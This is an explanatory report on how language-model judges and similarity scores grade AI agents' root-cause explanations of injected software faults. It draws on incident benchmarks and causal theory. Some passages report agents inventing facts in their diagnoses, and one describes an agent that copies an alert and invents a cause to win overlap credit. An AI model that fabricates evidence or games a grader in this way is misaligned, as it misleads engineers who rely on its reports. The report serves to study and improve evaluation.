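# Reference-answer anchoring when language models grade incident explanations against a known fault

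## How an injected fault becomes the answer key for a judge

Reference anchoring is a judge's tendency to grade an answer's likeness to a reference answer instead of its correctness. The judge is a language model that grades another model's answer, in this case an AI agent's diagnosis of a software outage. To test the agent, engineers break a running test system on purpose, ask the agent to explain what went wrong, and have the judge compare the explanation with their own written description of the fault. That description is true, since the engineers caused the fault, but it is only one way to describe what happened. An agent can be right in quite different words, or use the engineers' words and still be wrong.

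An incident is a failure that users notice, such as a web shop whose pages load slowly or return error messages. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) for diagnosing and repairing incidents, uses older terms to describe how an incident develops. A fault is the root cause, such as a bug or a wrong setting. The fault can produce abnormal behaviour inside the system, called an error, and an error that spreads until users see it is a failure. Site reliability engineers, who keep a service running, normally do the root cause analysis (RCA), which means finding and explaining the cause of an incident.

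Their work is hard partly because companies build large web applications as microservice systems, which consist of many small programs that call one another over a network. One program shows the catalogue, another takes payments, and a third sends email. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark, includes an imitation of Slack with 45 services in 47 pods. A pod holds a running copy of a program and is the smallest unit that Kubernetes, the software that commonly manages such systems, starts and stops. A fault in one program causes errors in the programs that depend on it, so alarms often go off far from the fault.

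The causal chain is the sequence of causes and effects that leads from the fault to the symptoms users see. *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) describes one from a real three-hour outage of a commercial data platform. To save money, staff were shrinking a cluster of machines that ran Elasticsearch, a search database, and they accidentally removed healthy machines. The main copy of some data failed while its replica was still starting up. The database could then no longer assign portions of its data to machines and went into an unhealthy state, services could not fetch data from it, and error rates rose on seven of them. The engineers received seven alerts about high error rates, which were only the last effect in this chain.

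Companies now sell agents for this kind of work. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) lists products from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Resolve AI, alongside open-source agents and general coding agents that engineers apply to their clusters. A repair based on a wrong diagnosis can cause further damage, so it matters how often the agents are right. Past outages are hard to use for measuring this because their causes are sometimes never found. Jha and colleagues found real incidents that engineers had ended without identifying the root cause. Fault injection avoids this problem because the tester deliberately breaks a running test system and therefore knows the true cause of the incident that follows.

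### From fault to score

The pipeline starts with a healthy application on a test cluster and a program that simulates customers. The tester then injects a fault. Several benchmarks use a demonstration web shop from the OpenTelemetry project, which includes feature flags for this purpose, settings that change how a program behaves while it runs. According to OpenTelemetry's *Feature Flags*, one flag gives the checkout service a bad address for the payment service, and another makes the email service leak memory. SREGym's tools can cause lower-level faults, including failing system calls and corrupted disk sectors. Clark and colleagues also try to inject faults and let the symptoms follow, because if a tool produces the symptoms directly, the only way to fix the outage is to stop the tool.

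The next component is the fault record, the written description of the injected fault that the judge will receive as the reference answer. In SREGym, it is a short prose description in the code that defines the problem. The published example begins by stating that the user-service has a misconfigured network port. ITBench's record is more structured and lists the components involved, the causal chain that connects them and the faulty condition. In both benchmarks, an author chooses the record's vocabulary and level of abstraction (how coarsely or finely an explanation describes a cause) when creating the problem, before any agent has tried to explain it.

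The agent then investigates without seeing the record. It can read logs (messages that programs write as they run), metrics (measurements over time) and traces (the path of a single request through the services), and on a live system it can run commands. ITBench's runner gives the agent access only after confirming that the expected alerts have fired. SREGym adds harmless disturbances, such as a pod that crashes and recovers, which the agent has to tell apart from the fault.

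The agent finishes by submitting an explanation. SREGym requires a diagnosis in ordinary prose. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on ITBench incidents, requires a structured file instead. The file lists the components that caused the incident and those that were only affected by it, and it gives each causal link as a source, a target, a condition and an effect. The conditions and effects are still free text.

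The tester gives the judge the record and the explanation in one prompt. The judge may return a pass or fail verdict, as in SREGym, or grade the reasoning 0, 0.5 or 1, as in the 2026 paper by Jha and colleagues. The benchmark combines these results over many incidents and repeated runs into the score people quote when comparing agents. Evaluating one agent on 50 incidents, with five runs of each, takes 250 calls to the judge.

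### Why a language model does the grading

A simple program can do the comparison if the agent submits only names. In Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), agents submit a list of the components they hold responsible, and the scorer checks it against IBM's list. The test is still hard. The best score was 47% in May 2026 and, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page, 56.2% in late November. But a name leaves out what was wrong with the component. An agent that blames the right configuration file may not know which setting in it caused the failure, or how.

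Free-text explanations contain that information, but simple programs grade them badly. Clark and colleagues found that agents often reported correct results but got no credit because their answers did not exactly match predefined labels. In 2025, Jha and colleagues had no automatic way to grade an agent's free-text account of what was wrong with a component, and planned to use a language model. Fu and colleagues found text patterns too brittle for checking whether an agent had named the fault, so they switched to grading the repair.

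However, a repair can succeed for the wrong reasons. In one ITBench incident, an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B blamed a memory limit when the real fault was corrupted HTTP requests, but it still cleared the alert by starting more copies of the email service. Checking whether an agent understood the incident therefore requires reading its explanation. Human experts could do this, but *Incident-Arena* alone involved 3,000 trials. A language model can read that many explanations and can, at least in principle, recognise a correct one even when the wording is unfamiliar.

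### Three kinds of grading, two kinds of error

In reference-guided grading, the judge receives the fault record along with instructions or a rubric for using it. SREGym does this with a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the agent's diagnosis.

Reference-free grading uses the evidence, the agent's reasoning or the effect of a repair instead of the fault record. *Incident-Arena*, for example, checks whether the application stays healthy under fresh traffic after the agent submits its repair.

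In claim-matching grading, the grader splits the answer and the record into individual claims or causal links and compares them one by one. An answer can earn credit for the claims or links it gets right and lose credit for those it misses or invents.

Any of these can produce two kinds of error. A false rejection, where the judge marks a correct explanation wrong, makes an agent look worse than it is. A false acceptance, where the judge marks a wrong explanation correct, is probably more dangerous in practice, since an engineer who trusts the agent's score may repair the wrong thing.

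### The running incident

ITBench's Scenario 1 is a traffic overload in the OpenTelemetry shop. A few parts of the shop need explaining first. A service named flagd manages the feature flags, and flagd-config holds its settings. The load generator is the program that imitates customers. Its deployment is the Kubernetes object that determines how many of its pods run and with what settings, and its service is a stable network name for those pods. At the entrance to the shop stands frontend-proxy, which passes incoming requests on to the rest. The fault record that Jha and colleagues print in the 2026 paper has four causal links:

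1. An update to flagd-config enables higher traffic, and the load-generator deployment applies the new configuration.
2. The deployment rolls out pods, which now have the higher setting.
3. The pods generate a large number of requests, and the load-generator service receives a high volume of them.
4. The volume overloads frontend-proxy, and error rate and latency (the delay before a response) rise above their thresholds.

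The printed record does not name the flag. An earlier version of the OpenTelemetry page lists `loadgeneratorFloodHomepage`, which floods the shop's homepage with requests, and a change of that sort would fit. The third link is also slightly odd, because a Kubernetes service normally directs traffic to its pods. An engineer describing this incident from scratch might leave out the load-generator service.

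The record allows for some variation in names. It marks flagd-config, the load-generator deployment and the load-generator pod all as root causes, and it treats the load-generator service as an alias of the pod, so an agent that blames the service still gets credit. Text patterns match the random suffixes that Kubernetes adds to pod names. The causal links, however, each give one condition and one effect in a single wording, so the judge has to decide which other wordings mean the same thing.

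### Five test answers

Suppose that five agents investigate Scenario 1 and submit the following explanations.

| | Explanation | Should it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| A | An update to flagd-config enabled higher traffic. The load-generator deployment applied the new config and rolled out pods. The load-generator pod generated a high number of requests, the load-generator service received high request volume, and frontend-proxy became overloaded, with error rate and latency above threshold. | Yes |
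| B | Someone turned up the number of simulated shoppers in the feature-flag settings. Kubernetes restarted the traffic simulator with the new value, its containers fired off far more page views, the surge went out under the simulator's network name, and the gateway at the shop's entrance could not keep up. Visitors got slow pages and failures. | Yes |
| C | A configuration change caused a traffic surge that overloaded the edge proxy. | Depends on the level of detail the task asks for |
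| D | An overloaded frontend-proxy pushed high request volume back onto the load-generator service. The load-generator pod then generated a high number of requests, the load-generator deployment rolled out pods to cope, and the rollout updated flagd-config to enable higher traffic. | No |
| E | A configuration problem. | No |

A nearly copies the record. B uses different words and different names for the parts, but it is equivalent because it names the same cause and supports the same predictions about what would have prevented the incident. An engineer who read either one would know to undo the change to the flag settings. D uses the record's terms almost entirely but reverses cause and effect. An engineer who believed it would start by repairing or enlarging the proxy, while the load generator kept flooding the shop. E is true but vague. It fits a wrong port, a missing password and many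 other faults equally well, so it gives an engineer almost nothing to act on.

C is harder to grade. It has the direction of causation right and identifies the kind of change, the mechanism and where the damage appeared. That is enough if the task is to say in general what brought the shop down. If the task is to say which setting to change back, an engineer given C would still have to search through every recent configuration change, and a grader could reasonably fail it. SREGym, for example, looks for concrete details such as the wrong port value. Whoever writes the task has to decide how specific an answer must be and tell both the agent and the judge. The record alone does not settle this, because its level of detail reflects how much the record's author knew about the fault, which may be more than the task requires.

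A judge with the record in its prompt may instead rank the answers by their likeness to the record, because comparing two texts is simpler than working out whether one chain of events could have produced the symptoms. A still comes first. D comes second because it shares vocabulary with the record, and B drops towards the bottom with E because it shares so few terms. If the judge passes the top two, it falsely accepts D and falsely rejects B. A strict and accurate judge would also pass two of the five answers, A and B, so the average score doesn't reveal these errors.

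## One fault can have several correct explanations

Answer B in the running incident describes the same events as the fault record in different words, so a judge that fails it has made a mistake. To be confident of this, we need a standard for "the same explanation" that does not depend on wording. Work on causation in philosophy and computer science provides one, and it suits outages well because it is based on what would have happened if somebody had changed something.

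### What would have prevented the outage

The interventionist account of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward developed at length, holds that C causes E if changing C, in a way that can affect E only through C, would change E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* compares causes, on accounts of this kind, to handles for moving their effects. A barometer's reading goes with storms because air pressure drives both, but moving the needle doesn't bring on a storm. Similarly, when frontend-proxy is overloaded, an alert fires and customers see errors, but silencing the alert doesn't stop the errors.

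Joseph Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl turned this idea into a definition for single events. In the version from Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), a variable X having the value x is an actual cause of a symptom if three conditions hold:

- X had the value x, and the symptom occurred.
- Some other value of X would have removed the symptom, if necessary with certain other variables held at the values they actually had.
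- If X stands for several variables together, no smaller group of them meets the conditions above.

Scenario 1 needs only four variables, each with a normal and a bad value: the traffic flag, the load-generator pods, the volume of requests and the state of frontend-proxy. Each variable after the first takes its value from the one before. During the incident all four were bad. If the flag had been normal, the pods would have started with the normal setting, the volume would have stayed low and the proxy would have stayed healthy. The raised flag is therefore an actual cause of the overload.

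That example didn't require holding anything fixed, because the clause is for cases with a backup cause. Suppose a scheduled load test would have flooded the shop if the flag had stayed normal. Resetting the flag would then not have prevented the flood, so the flag would seem not to be the cause. But the load test did not actually run. If we hold it at "not running" and reset the flag, the proxy stays healthy, so the flag still counts as the cause.

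The definition also counts the pods, the request volume and the proxy's ordinary capacity as actual causes, the last because a much larger proxy would have handled the load. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argued that causality depends on more than the equations linking the variables, and added a theory of what normally holds. With that addition, the flag stands out because somebody had changed it from its usual value, while the proxy was the size it had always been.

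Two explanations are equivalent if they name the same departure from normal and agree about which changes would have prevented the symptom. A grader has to check more than one change, because answers A and D both imply that a bigger proxy would have helped, even though D reverses the causal order. A also implies that resetting the flag would have prevented the overload, while D implies that the flag changed last, so resetting it would have made no difference. *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* cites the classic example of this asymmetry, a flagpole whose height explains the length of its shadow but isn't explained by it. B agrees with A about every change an engineer might try, despite its unfamiliar vocabulary.

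Halpern conceded in 2015 that he knew of no convincing way to show that any definition of actual cause is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful. A useful definition is probably enough for grading. Engineers with a test cluster can reset the flag and watch what happens, a test that most philosophical examples don't allow.

### When a coarser cause is still the right cause

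The philosopher Stephen Yablo argued that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with enough detail to make the difference and no more. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet one. Redness is a better cause here than scarletness. "It pecked because the thing was scarlet" is true in a way, but it wrongly suggests that the pigeon would not have pecked at a crimson one.

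Suppose someone set the traffic flag to 50, and any value above 20 overloads the proxy. "Someone set the flag to 50" is accurate, but "someone raised the flag far above normal" is a better guide to when the overload happens, because the overload doesn't require a value of exactly 50. A judge that fails the second explanation for omitting the number would be penalizing it over a detail that made no difference.

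Formal work on causal abstraction makes this precise. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, worked out when a coarse causal model keeps the causal meaning of a detailed one. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) explains that under their test, making a change in the detailed model and then describing the result coarsely must give the same description as making the matching change directly in the coarse model.

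A coarse model might label the flag "normal" at 20 or less and "high" above 20. Lowering the flag from 50 to 10 in the detailed model leaves the proxy healthy, and so does changing it from "high" to "normal" in the coarse model. The two models agree for every value in either band, so the coarse description loses nothing that matters to the overload. If the cutoff were 40 instead, a flag set to 30 would count as "normal" but still overload the proxy. The models would then disagree, and the coarse one would mislead anyone who relied on it. Real thresholds are less sharp, and later researchers have developed approximate versions of the test.

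Whether a coarse model passes also depends on which changes people are allowed to make. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example that replaces individual people's votes with the totals of three groups. This replacement works only if nobody may change a single person's vote, because it is unclear which change to the group totals would correspond to that.

The same goes for answer C, about a configuration change and a traffic surge. It is equivalent to A for an operator who can only roll back everything deployed in the past hour, but not for one who has to edit a single setting.

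### Differences that a judge should accept

Correct explanations of one fault can differ from the record in at least five ways.

| Difference | Example from Scenario 1 | Harmless as long as |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "fired off far more page views" for "generated a large number of requests" | cause and effect keep their places |
| Another name for a component | "the gateway at the shop's entrance" for frontend-proxy | the name fits only one component |
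| Coarser or finer detail | "raised the traffic setting" for "set the flag to 50" | the description separates settings that cause the overload from settings that don't |
| Skipped links | the flag change overloaded the proxy, with no mention of the rollout | nobody needs to act on the missing link |
| A chain that starts earlier or later | an answer that begins with the flood of requests, or with the person who changed the flag | the answer still reaches the cause that the task asks for |

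An answer more specific than the recorded fault contains the recorded information, provided the extra detail is true, but a less specific answer may not contain enough. For example, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) labels each fault as a tree that runs from the service down through the pod and the container to, in some cases, a single function. If a function is faulty, so is the service that contains it, but a faulty service could have its fault anywhere inside.

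There is formal support for skipping links in a causal explanation. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a model can leave out intermediate steps and downstream effects and still give the right answers about changes to the remaining variables. The philosopher of science Carl Craver, known for defending detailed mechanistic explanations, also accepts that people often omit details for legitimate pragmatic reasons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. But agents also get links wrong, which is different from omitting them. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) reports that in OpenRCA 2.0, a benchmark with annotated causal paths, 76.0% of agents named a correct service but only 61.5% followed a verified path.

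The last row of the table causes the most trouble. Jha and colleagues describe an online shop whose frontend calls a gateway, which calls a processor, which calls a database. A flash sale brings more traffic, each step amplifies the load a little, and the database runs out of memory. Its log shows an out-of-memory error, which looks like an obvious root cause and, by the Halpern-Pearl definition, is an actual cause of the errors that customers see. But an operator who accepts this explanation will restart the database, and the memory will fill up again. To find the sale, the operator has to notice that the database's incoming traffic is 30% above normal and trace the excess back through the processor and the gateway.

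In a less clear-cut example from SREGym, a disk problem makes reads fail intermittently on one machine. Clark and colleagues found that the agents blamed the application's own error handling, and none proposed checking the disk. Better error handling might well have kept the application running, but the judge was right to mark the agents down because the disk would still be failing after their fix.

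A chain can also start too early, at least in principle, because every configuration change has earlier causes, such as the person who made it and the deadline that person faced. Jha and colleagues have a workable stopping rule. They look for the smallest set of origins that explains all the abnormal observations, and each origin must have an identifiable change in its configuration, deployment or resources. Under this rule, the chain in Scenario 1 starts at the flag. An answer that also says who changed the flag and why is just as correct.

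### Why answer E is not equivalent

Answer E blames "a configuration problem", which is true but coarser than C, and it fails the test of the two routes. A raised traffic flag, a wrong payment address and a missing password are all configuration problems a shop can have. If the flag were replaced by one of the other two, the shop would still have a configuration problem, but payments or logins would fail instead of the proxy being overloaded. The symptom therefore can't be predicted from E alone.

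Proportionality alone would not rule out every empty answer. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that criteria of this sort can favor explanations so high-level that they are virtually vacuous. For example, "something happened that was sufficient to overload the proxy" is perfectly proportional because it covers all the states that lead to the overload and no others, but it is useless to an operator. A grader should therefore also require that the explanation identify something an operator could find and change.

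How precise an explanation has to be depends on the repair. To undo the change in Scenario 1, an operator needs to know which setting to look for, which B conveys and E does not. The number 50 adds little by comparison, but the exact old value would also matter if the shop's normal level were unclear, for instance because several teams had been adjusting the flag.

### When the record does not match the evidence

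The fault record describes what the injection script did, which this report has so far treated as the true cause of the incident. The agent sees only the telemetry (the logs, metrics and traces), which may not match the record.

Fang and colleagues injected 9,152 faults into Train-Ticket, a test application with 50 services that imitates a ticket-booking site, and 84.4% had no detectable effect on users. Nearly all of the first attempts to overload processors or memory failed because the stress was either too weak to affect the application or so strong that the operating system killed the program producing it. Many faults in application code had no effect because the simulated customers never triggered that code. Aborted web requests, by contrast, disrupted users every time. The researchers kept only the 1,430 cases with a visible effect.

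A benchmark without such a filter can include faults that explain none of the observed symptoms. In 737 cases from older datasets, Fang and colleagues found that 18% showed no pronounced symptom in any service, and another 14% showed stronger symptoms outside the faulty service than in it. Their measure was rough, counting a symptom as pronounced if, for example, a relevant metric doubled, so some of the 18% may still contain subtle clues. The 14% are not necessarily flawed, since real faults often do the most harm to neighbouring services. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can also discard faults that degrade the system without visibly affecting users.

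To check *OpenRCA*, a benchmark of failures from a telecom database, a bank and an online market, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had three experienced engineers try to recover the labelled cause of each of 412 records from the telemetry. They removed 77 records, nearly a fifth, because the telemetry was missing, pointed to no cause or pointed to a different one, which left 335.

Some doubtful cases may have survived. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn't Root Cause Analysis* discusses three from the bank. In one, the label is high memory usage on a database server, but usage was about 98% before, during and after the supposed onset. In another, the label is high disk usage on one web server, but 13 components behaved abnormally, many of them more so than that server. In the third, the labelled component and its twin showed nearly identical patterns, and the labelled one got faster during the incident.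 Traversal sells a diagnosis product, so it has an interest in showing that the benchmark misses what its product does. It also picked the cases itself, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. But the descriptions are specific enough to check against the data, and the memory case is hard to dispute if the figures are right.

In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) examined 70 online market cases from the same benchmark and found abnormal metrics at the labelled component in 69 of them. It is reassuring that some evidence was there, but this does not show that the evidence pointed to that component rather than to another. Their audit gave a language model the label and asked it to reconstruct a chain of evidence leading there. They warn that a model given the answer can build a chain that the evidence alone would not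 single out. The two engineers who checked a sample of the results had also seen the labels.

Gopal and Krishnan came across a further problem with timing. Their agent was instructed to prefer the component whose trouble began earliest. On one part of the market data, removing that instruction raised the number of solved cases from 11 to 19 out of 78. They suspect, but have not directly tested, that each half-hour of telemetry often begins with lingering effects of the previous fault. If they are right, an agent could describe a real fault and fail because the benchmark assigns it to a different incident. Fang and colleagues avoid this by redeploying the whole application after every fault injection.

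Suppose the telemetry fits two causes equally well and the agent picks the one that the tester did not inject. The answer is wrong, so the judge is right to fail it, but another agent that guessed the injected cause would pass only by luck. The sensible course is to drop the case, as Xu and colleagues did, or to accept "the evidence fits both causes equally well" as the correct answer.

If the record omits a fault that contributed to the incident, failing an agent that finds it is a false rejection. Fang and colleagues excluded the GAIA dataset from part of their study because its logs showed many injected faults but its labels covered only a small subset of them.

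### When two causes act together

A failure that has no single cause can be hard to record accurately, even with care. SREGym includes metastable failures, in which a passing disturbance causes a collapse that continues after the disturbance has ended. Clark and colleagues build one in a hotel-booking application. They configure its services to give up on a call after 50 milliseconds and to retry up to 30 times, then send it 3,000 requests per second, which it can barely handle. When they briefly put the processors under stress, calls slow down and time out, every service retries at once, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the processors have recovered.

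By the Halpern-Pearl definition, the retry settings and the processor stress are both actual causes, because the collapse would not have happened if either had been absent. Once the collapse is under way, relieving the processors no longer helps, but reducing the retries probably would. An explanation that names only the stress is correct about prevention but leads the operator to the wrong repair. One that names only the retry settings leads to a useful repair but doesn't explain why the system had been running acceptably until then.

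No agent that Clark and colleagues tested identified both interacting components. The agents reliably found the part that was visible in the application's traces and configuration. In one run, OpenAI's coding agent Codex found the resource constraint instead and dismissed the application's part as a mere after-effect, which the researchers count as right about the location and wrong about the scope. (Scope is one of the things that SREGym's checklist asks about.)

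The paper itself describes the trigger in two ways. Clark and colleagues call the processor stress the trigger when they explain how they built the problem, but their results describe an "application-level trigger" and a separate resource constraint. Both descriptions make sense, and presumably they refer to the same setup. An agent that called the retry settings the trigger would still agree with one passage and contradict the other, so a judge that took the word "trigger" into account would grade it differently depending on which passage was in the record.

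If two faults occur together and either alone would have caused the outage, removing just one would not have prevented it. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the cause is the pair, and each fault is only part of a cause. He notes that what people call causes in everyday language often turn out to be such parts. Most engineers would therefore accept an agent's explanation that names only one of the two faults, but that explanation wrongly implies that fixing that fault would have prevented the outage.

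Sometimes the tester injects two faults, but only one affects users. In another SREGym problem, a wrong network port breaks a service that handles user IDs, while a scheduling error keeps a monitoring pod from starting. The scheduling error doesn't affect users, so an answer that identifies only the wrong port fully explains the outage, even though it covers just one of the two injected faults.

### Stating the level of detail in the task

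A benchmark designer could object that accepting answers at different levels of detail makes scores inconsistent. If one judge accepts "a configuration change" and another requires the flag, the same agent gets two different scores, and nobody can compare results across papers. A benchmark therefore has to set one level of detail for every answer, the designer might say, even if some good answers fail.

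The objection is right that the level must be fixed, but the designer can state it in the task, as OpenRCA does. Each question specifies which of the component, time and reason to give, and the prompt lists every permitted component and reason, which makes answers easy to compare. Xu and colleagues added the lists to prevent errors from differences in wording.

The drawback is that the agent no longer has to come up with an explanation. It chooses from a fixed list, which in the online market has 44 components and 15 reasons, and it can't express a cause missing from the list or a chain of several steps. The list also doesn't entirely solve the wording problem. Gopal and Krishnan needed an extra step in which a language model translates their agent's conclusions into the permitted terms, and a correct conclusion could be mistranslated or left out.

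Free-text tasks can state the level too. With a tree of labels like the one from Fang and colleagues, a benchmark can ask for the service, the pod or the function and accept any answer at that level or finer. (Their own experiments scored only the service, because all the methods had only that level in common.) For Scenario 1 the instruction might read: "Identify the setting that must be changed back, and explain how it led to the errors that users saw. Any clear name for a component will do, and you may leave out intermediate steps." Under that instruction B passes and C fails, but the agent that wrote C would have been given the grading criterion in advance.

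## Credit for sharing the reference's words

Stating the level of detail in the task settles how to grade answer C. It doesn't help with answer D, which has plenty of detail in the record's own terms but reverses the causal order. Passing D is a false acceptance. The clearest examples of this error come from the text-similarity programs that researchers have used for years to score incident explanations, because these programs compare only wording.

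### Scoring an explanation by its similarity to the record

Three scores are common in this field:

- BLEU-4 measures how many of the answer's single words and two-, three- and four-word phrases also occur in the reference, with a penalty for short answers.
- ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.
- BERTScore uses a small language model, BERT, to represent each word by a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. It then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text, so synonyms can earn credit.

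A simpler score is enough to show the problem in Scenario 1. Answer A nearly copies the fault record, so it can stand in for the record. The score is twice the number of distinct words an answer shares with A, divided by the sum of the answer's distinct words and A's 37. It ranges from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (the same vocabulary). The last column uses the same formula, but replaces the shared words with the length of ROUGE-L's longest common subsequence and the distinct-word counts with the texts' full lengths.

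| Answer | Correct? | Different words | Shared with A | Word overlap | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Yes | 46 | 8 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| D | No | 32 | 24 | 0.70 | 0.36 |

D scores much higher than B on both measures. Five of the eight words B shares with A are "the", "of", "with", "out" and "and". ROUGE-L considers word order, but D still scores well because it keeps whole phrases intact when it reverses the order of the events, including a run of eight words that starts with "generated a high number of requests". B doesn't share even a three-word phrase with A, so its BLEU-4 score is zero unless the scorer smooths the counts. BERTScore would probably give B more credit, since "gateway" and "proxy" have related meanings. It would be unlikely to give D much less, because most of D's words have an exact match in A.

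### What engineers thought of high-scoring explanations

In *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) trained several models on the company's past incidents and asked them to explain 2,621 new ones. RoBERTa achieved the highest ROUGE-L score for a first suggestion, 12.83 out of 100, while OpenAI's far larger Davinci scored 8.53. But RoBERTa produced only 160 different explanations for those incidents. A sentence like "There is a bug in the code" could be part of almost any root cause, so it gets some credit for almost every incident.

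The researchers then interviewed 25 engineers who had handled recent incidents and asked them to rate the explanations for correctness from 1 to 5. RoBERTa averaged 1.56 and Davinci 2.88. The comparison somewhat favors Davinci, because the engineers first chose the best of its five suggestions, while RoBERTa offered only one. Still, several engineers complained that the smaller models' answers were generic. Correlations between the word-based scores and the engineers' ratings ranged from −0.42 to +0.62, and Ahmed and colleagues note that they would need more cases to draw a firm conclusion.

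Roy, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap, also at Microsoft, in *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis*. They compared several systems on 500 incidents. One put ten similar past incidents in the model's prompt, another added an instruction to reason step by step, and a third was an agent that searched past incidents as it worked. Two of the researchers also read about 100 explanations from each of these three systems and checked them for correctness and for factual errors, such as mentioning a cluster restart that never happened.

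| System | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Correct | Fabricated content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten past incidents in the prompt | 20.30 | 0.866 | 39% | 40% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 19.91 | 0.865 | 39% | 12% |
| Searching agent | 17.43 | 0.857 | 35% | 4% |

The BERTScores are within 0.01 of one another, while the rate of fabrication differs tenfold. ROUGE-L is slightly worse than uninformative here, since the system that fabricates most scores highest. Vocabulary probably explains part of this. When Roy and colleagues raised the number of past incidents in the prompt from three to ten, ROUGE-L rose from 18.48 to 20.30 and BERTScore barely moved. They suspect that the extra incidents gave the model more of the company's technical terms to use. The agent's low rate of fabrication is less impressive than it looks, because in 39 of 97 cases it said it had too little evidence to name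 a cause. An engineer would still be better off with that answer than with an invented one.

Similarity scores can rank two systems correctly when one is much better than the other. In *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4*, Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 examples of past incidents and compared it with a version of GPT-3 trained on such incidents. GPT-4 scored 24.8% higher on average across the similarity scores, and the engineers responsible for the incidents rated it 43.5% higher on correctness.

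### The file-upload incident

The Microsoft data are confidential, but *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) provides a public alternative, built from 950 incident reports published by Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. The reference is the cause that the company's engineers gave afterwards, since nobody injected these faults. The researchers gave eight models each incident's title and a summary, with any sentence that revealed the cause removed, and asked them what had gone wrong.

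One of the reports concerns an outage in July 2022, when Google's customers could not attach files to support cases for five and a half hours. According to the reference, the cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes incoming requests among servers. The model's answer described a failure in the file-upload function, probably in "the backend service, API, or database". This is wrong, and so broad that an engineer would have to look in three places, none of them the load balancer. Tran and colleagues present it as a failed prediction with high similarity scores, though they don't give the figures. By the simple count used above, the answer contains 10 of the 22 different words in the reference, including "file", "upload", "users" and "files", but not "configuration", "change", "load" or "balancer".

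Tran and colleagues trace this to how people write root causes, often in the form "A due to B", where A is the consequence users noticed and B is the underlying cause. The incident summary usually mentions A already, so a model can repeat it and get credit for half the sentence without diagnosing anything.

The same trick would work in Scenario 1. Suppose an agent copies the alert and invents a cause: "Frontend-proxy became overloaded, with error rate and latency above threshold, due to a memory leak." Twelve of its 15 different words appear in A, giving it an overlap score of 0.46. That is more than twice the score of B, which is entirely correct.

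The researchers drew 25 incidents from each of the five sources and read the root causes that three of the models had proposed, 375 in all. They judged 99 correct, or 26%. Only 7 of the 99 matched the reference precisely. Another 90 agreed with it but left out details, and 2 agreed with it but also contained factual errors. Among the 276 wrong answers, 84 contained factual errors, 73 had faulty reasoning, and 16 declined to name a cause. The remaining 103 were wrong for no identifiable reason.

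If a grader required a precise match, the success rate would drop from 26% to about 2%. Most correct answers therefore resemble answer C, and the grader's main task is to distinguish them from equally vague wrong answers. Word overlap is poorly suited to this task because both kinds of answer use the incident's general vocabulary and lack the specific terms that would identify the cause.

### How far a language-model judge escapes

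Tran and colleagues acknowledge that similarity scores don't necessarily capture correctness, but they decided against using a language-model judge and left it for future work. They give three reasons: models tend to score their own answers higher, diagnosing incidents takes specialist knowledge that general models lack, and verdicts change from run to run and with the wording of the prompt.

A careful setup can reduce two of these problems. *SecRespond* (2026), which tests agents on responding to computer break-ins, reports that none of its three judges, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, noticeably favoured models from its own family. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, had three models grade 996 school science answers three times each and found the repeated scores highly consistent, with reliability coefficients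 of at least 0.93 even for single runs. The lack of specialist knowledge is harder to fix, but a judge that has the fault record doesn't need to diagnose the incident. Noticing that D contradicts the record mostly takes careful reading.

Language-model judges can grade answers more accurately than similarity scores do. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on four sets of questions about short texts. A scorer based on ROUGE-L gave the right verdict on 67% to 77% of answers, depending on the set, and the mid-sized judge Gemma-3 12B did so on 81% to 93%. A verdict counted as right if it matched that of another language model, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time on a sample. The judge's size matters, though, since one with only 0.6 billion parameters did worse than the ROUGE-L scorer on three of the four sets.

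In image captioning, changing the grader can reverse a model's ranking. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes a model that ranked last of 14 on word-based precision but first according to a language-model judge. The researchers checked 200 of the judge's decisions against the images and agreed with the judge.

### Wrong answers in the reference's words

A direct test of false acceptance needs wrong answers that deliberately borrow the reference's wording. Kostiuk, Vitman and colleagues (2025), in *The Veln(ia)s is in the Details*, built such a test from Wikipedia-based questions in Latvian and Lithuanian. They had language models write wrong answers that kept as many of the reference's words as possible and changed only the key ones, for example by moving Latvia's declaration of independence from 1918 to 1920. Correct answers could depart further from the reference,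 by using synonyms or adding background. The judges then labelled each of 7,842 answers as matching its reference or not.

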